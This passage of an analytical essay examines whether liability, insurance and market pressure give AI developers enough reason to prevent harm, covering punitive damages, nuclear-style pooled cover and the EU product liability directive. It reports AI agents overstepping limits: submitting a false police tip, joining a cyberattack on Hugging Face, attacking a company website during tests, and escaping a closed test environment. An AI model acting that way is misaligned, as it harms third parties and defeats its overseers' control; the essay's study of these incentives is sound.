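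Any reaction from customers is hard to see. OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50% to $10 billion in the July–September quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), but the breach became public only in the last days of that quarter. Sales then stopped growing. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that insiders blamed a disappointing new model and customers who weren't increasing their spending. Some customers may have held back over safety, but nobody quoted in the article gave that as a reason.

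Anthropic's best-known case was smaller. On 18 July its model Claude Haiku 4.5, which had been assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about this until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. The website's records then showed that the tip had been marked as spam and never reached them. The police pointed out that such cases involve grieving families and investigators. A more convincing false tip could have wasted the investigators' time.

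Anthropic briefed the White House on the cases that involved government agencies and said it was changing how it trains its models. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), it sold shares to the public six weeks later at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and they rose from $83 to close the first day at $97.17. Investors might have paid even more without the incident, but the effect would be far too small to detect. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, economists will be able to run event studies on its future accidents.

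Neither victim had noticed anything before the developer contacted them. A developer that never searched its old records would have avoided the criticism, so outside pressure works only if companies look for problems and report them. OpenAI and Anthropic did both, though slowly.

Other intrusions were more serious. In July hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate test runs. An outside partner had built the tests, and a mistake in the setup had left the model connected to the internet. If Anthropic hadn't owned up, the company would have had to work out whether to blame the developer or the partner.

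These incidents happened in the developers' own research and testing, so even a perfectly informed buyer would have seen no difference in the finished product. The electroplating company's customers would have seen no difference either, but an AI developer can do the damage before selling the product to anyone.

### Misuse against people who never bought the product

Sometimes the customer wants to cause harm. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and to demand ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. A safeguard that made the tool refuse would have been very valuable to those organisations, but the criminal would have preferred the tool without it.

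A hospital that pays for an AI model would prefer criminals not to have it, but it can't protect itself by cancelling its own subscription. It also notices when a safeguard blocks a legitimate request. Honest customers may therefore move to a less cautious developer, even if stricter safeguards on every model would make them all safer.

Demand can strongly favour a harmful feature, as it did with the chatbot Grok. Around the beginning of 2026, users had Grok alter photographs of real women and children to undress them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days. Its developer, xAI, first limited image-making on its social network, X, to paying subscribers. It blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes only after Indonesia and Malaysia had cut off access to Grok and Ofcom, the British communications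 regulator, had opened an investigation into X. The harm was immediate and everyone knew whose product was responsible, but the people in the photographs were not customers who could take their business elsewhere.

The third-party condition clearly fails for frontier AI, because much of the possible harm from misuse and from escaped agents would fall on people who aren't buyers. Some buyers may still leave an AI company over harm to strangers, since drivers punished BP a little for an oil spill that didn't affect them. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that AI companies should have to publish a second prospectus about the risks to everyone other than investors.

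### What the leading developers could pay

The leading AI developers are much richer than the judgment-proof oil producers of Texas. OpenAI was raising money in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from the prospectus that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the share sale.

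Their insurance is small by comparison. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for new AI risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. The business news site PYMNTS notes that another source put the amount "significantly lower". The table compares that policy and two companies' market values with several sizes of harm. In 2020 the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated that the Covid pandemic would cost the United States about $16 trillion.

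| Harm | Share that $300 million of insurance covers | Share that a firm worth $500 billion bears | Share that a firm worth $1.25 trillion bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 billion (Anthropic's settlement with authors over copyright) | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| $5.4 billion (estimated cost to large US companies of CrowdStrike's faulty software update in 2024) | 5.6% | 100% | 100% |
| $500 billion | 0.06% | 100%, leaving nothing | 100% |
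| $5 trillion | 0.006% | 10% | 25% |
| $16 trillion (estimated US cost of Covid) | 0.002% | 3% | 8% |

Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $5 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $50 billion a year, but the owners can lose at most $500 billion, so their own expected loss is only $5 billion a year. A safeguard that halves the risk prevents $25 billion of expected harm and saves the owners $2.5 billion. They will pay for it if it costs $2 billion but not if it costs $10 billion, even though its benefit to society exceeds either price.

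Liability may add less incentive than this suggests. After a catastrophe of that size, governments would probably close the company and customers would leave, so the owners would lose their $500 billion even if no one sued. The safeguard would therefore be worth the same $2.5 billion to them without liability.

The victims would also collect much less than $500 billion. A company's market value consists largely of the profits investors expect it to make, and those would disappear with the business. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and suppliers with unpaid contracts would compete with victims for whatever remained. OpenAI would have less money to draw on, since it made an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

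The leading developers can therefore pay for the kinds of harm that have so far reached court, even when the settlements are very large, but they can't pay for a catastrophe. A small company that downloads a powerful model, removes its safeguards and sells the result may be unable to pay for even a modest accident.

### Exclusions and new policies

Insurers could in theory cover damages that a developer cannot pay. But Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said in 2025 that the industry did not have enough capacity for companies that provide models (Insurance Journal, 2025). Anthropic warned investors in its 2026 prospectus that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity and expertise to cover a catastrophic incident, according to *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026). Insurers need that expertise if they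 are to inspect risks as well as pay for losses.

OpenAI has considered setting aside investors' money, possibly in a captive, an insurance company that a business creates to cover itself. A captive wouldn't make OpenAI any richer, but it could protect some money for victims that the company might otherwise spend on computers. It wouldn't bring in an independent inspector with its own money at risk.

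Insurers have also begun to exclude AI-related losses from ordinary business policies. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to use their own exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to apply them yet. Kalinich told the newspaper that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a developer's mistake that caused losses at thousands of its customers on the same day.

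When exclusions leave a business to bear the whole loss from a chatbot's mistakes, it has more reason to choose a safer chatbot. But a stranger whom the chatbot harms may then find that nobody in the chain has enough money to pay.

Other insurers have started to sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 the Canadian start-up Armilla arranged a policy through Lloyd's of London that pays when a company faces claims because its AI tool performed worse than expected. The policy might cover a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that opened the same year, audits AI agents against a standard it wrote and arranges insurance for those that pass.

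These policies resemble boiler insurance, because an insurer can test the product, learn from many small losses and limit the payout. They mostly protect the businesses that use AI against everyday failures, and do little about a catastrophe.

### Making developers pay for a catastrophe in advance

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil suggests that courts use smaller accidents to charge AI developers for risking catastrophes they could not pay for. If an AI system does limited harm in a way that could easily have been far worse, the court would add punitive damages to reflect the part of the larger harm for which no one could have collected compensation.

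Here is the calculation with invented numbers. A company worth $500 billion has a 2% chance each year of causing a $100 million accident and a 0.01% chance of causing a $5 trillion catastrophe. After the catastrophe, $4.5 trillion of the damages would go unpaid, which amounts to an expected $450 million a year. To recover that from the 2% of years with a small accident, a court would have to award

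$450 million ÷ 0.02 = $22.5 billion

in punitive damages, on top of $100 million in compensation. The company's expected payments would then be $502 million a year, equal to the expected harm. It would also pay while it still had the money and before the catastrophe happened.

American law is a serious obstacle. Courts usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, a requirement Weil would drop. The Supreme Court also said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in the example is 225 times the compensation. An award of nine times would recover only $18 million of the expected $450 million. In 1993 the Court upheld an award 526 times the compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. But it has since ruled that juries can't use punitive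 damages to punish a company directly for harming people outside the case.

The calculation also depends on a probability that nobody knows. If a jury put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% instead of 0.01%, the award would rise to $225 billion. And a company might prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil recognises this and would tie the award to how closely the two risks are connected. But the approach doesn't help if a system's first serious failure is the catastrophe.

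Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. Insurers could then demand precautions before an accident. Requiring more cover than insurers can sell would amount to a ban, which could be right for some models, but legislators should make that decision openly. A smaller requirement might still remove careless small firms, as the Texas bonds seem to have done, but it would be a weaker check on OpenAI or Anthropic, which could easily afford a modest policy.

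### The nuclear model

Nuclear power in the United States already has compulsory cover for very large accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and later amendments, each large nuclear site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all large reactors must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. The insurance and contributions together provide a little over $16 billion. The law caps the industry's liability at that amount, and Congress has promised to consider what else to do for the victims if damages exceed it.

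The shared payment gives each operator a financial interest in how carefully the others behave. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, for which insurers eventually paid about $71 million, the operators founded an institute to inspect one another's plants. Trout recommended a similar approach for AI in a 2024 paper on the nuclear precedent. Under his proposal, the developer alone would be liable for a catastrophic accident, even if nobody proved it negligent. Its liability would be capped, and it would have to carry insurance to cover it. He argued that insurers would then pay for research into the risks and lobby for stricter safety rules.

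A version of this scheme for AI would have to be much larger. If five developers each promised $50 billion, the resulting $250 billion fund would cover 5% of a $5 trillion harm. The American nuclear fund would have covered less than a tenth of the roughly $190 billion that Japan's government estimated in 2016 for the Fukushima disaster. One accident could also ruin a large share of an AI fund's contributors, because AI has only a few leading developers, whereas dozens of reactors contribute to the nuclear fund.

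The cap is the most doubtful part. A limit near what a company could pay anyway would not reduce its liability by much, but $16 billion is only about 1.3% of OpenAI's valuation. If Congress copied that figure, it would protect OpenAI from most of the liability it already faces. Economists also treat the nuclear cap as a subsidy, although estimates of its value vary widely. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at $22 million a year for each reactor in 1990, and the Congressional Budget Office put it at about $600,000 in 2008. Nuclear operators also need a government licence and are under constant federal inspection, so their safety record doesn't show what liability and insurance could achieve alone.

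### The European product liability directive

The European Union has changed its ordinary liability law instead of writing special rules for catastrophes. Its new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was negligent.

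The directive helps with several of the problems that AI shares with older products. People who are not customers can also sue. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the claimant shows that this is likely. The court can also order the company to disclose evidence. A developer remains responsible for defects that its updates introduce. Claims normally expire after ten years, or after 25 if the injury is slow to appear.

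Still, many of the harms in the 2026 incidents would fall outside it. It compensates individuals for death, injury, recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, but it does not compensate a government agency for the cost of investigating a hacked portal. An agent that a developer is still testing is probably not a product on the market. In most countries a developer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, which is a useful defence for a company whose product even experts can't fully explain.

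The directive also does not require insurance. It abolishes the cap on total damages that the old rules allowed countries to set, but victims still cannot collect more than the liable firm can pay. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal to help people harmed by AI sue for negligence.

### Why OpenAI paused its training

Despite these weak incentives, AI companies have taken expensive precautions that customers did not demand. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the clearest case. After the Hugging Face attack, the company halted some research and stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. It also postponed its largest planned training run of that kind. Its new monitoring system used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored, and OpenAI reported "great cost and delays"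 to its research.

On 20 September another agent found a way to send queries from its closed test environment to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped running its most capable models altogether until 1 October. It is difficult to attribute either decision to lost sales, because revenue had grown so quickly over the summer.

One possible reason is existing or expected regulation. In May OpenAI (2026) had published a framework explaining how its practices fitted new laws in California and the European Union, and said some of these practices went beyond what the law required. By September it was also dealing with an angry Australian government. But as far as OpenAI's account shows, neither the California nor the European rules ordered a pause, so regulation can explain at most a wish to avoid stricter rules later. Fear of lawsuits may also have been a motive, since the agents had broken into other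 people's computers.

The risk of losing staff is a more specific explanation for the pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left without it, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI had recently lost its head of safety systems and several other senior people who worked on safety or ethics. Unlike the asbestos workers, AI researchers know more about the danger than anyone, and rival companies want to hire them. Their influence could fade, though, if the most worried researchers leave first and less worried colleagues replace them.

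OpenAI attributed the pause to its mission of ensuring that highly capable AI benefits everyone. That may be sincere, since the company stopped work before its next model, Astra, had harmed anyone, and did so partly because early evidence suggested that Astra might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. But reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index said OpenAI had weakened earlier promises to pause, so its mission alone doesn't guarantee much.

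Owners and managers would suffer in a catastrophe too. Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders plan to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price. That would leave them about $28 billion to lose, apart from their lives. But even someone who fears for their own life counts only a tiny part of the harm. An executive who accepts a one in 1,000 chance of dying in an AI disaster, in return for wealth or a cure for disease, might be imposing the same chance on eight billion people, which amounts to an expected eight million deaths. Personal exposure also doesn't always lead people to stop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25% and continues to build it, presumably because he believes that a careful company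 at the front of the race makes things better.

The evidence doesn't show how much each motive mattered, and several probably contributed. Staff pressure best explains why a company would pause when its sales were rising and no law required it. But both pauses followed incidents in which OpenAI's controls had failed, and after the first one the company's agents escaped again within five weeks of it announcing better security. A catastrophe might not leave a company time to learn from such failures.

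OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, did not follow either. Days before OpenAI announced the first pause, Anthropic said that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary if its staff followed them. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. The company also warned investors that delaying a model for more safety tests could hurt its competitive position and customer relationships.
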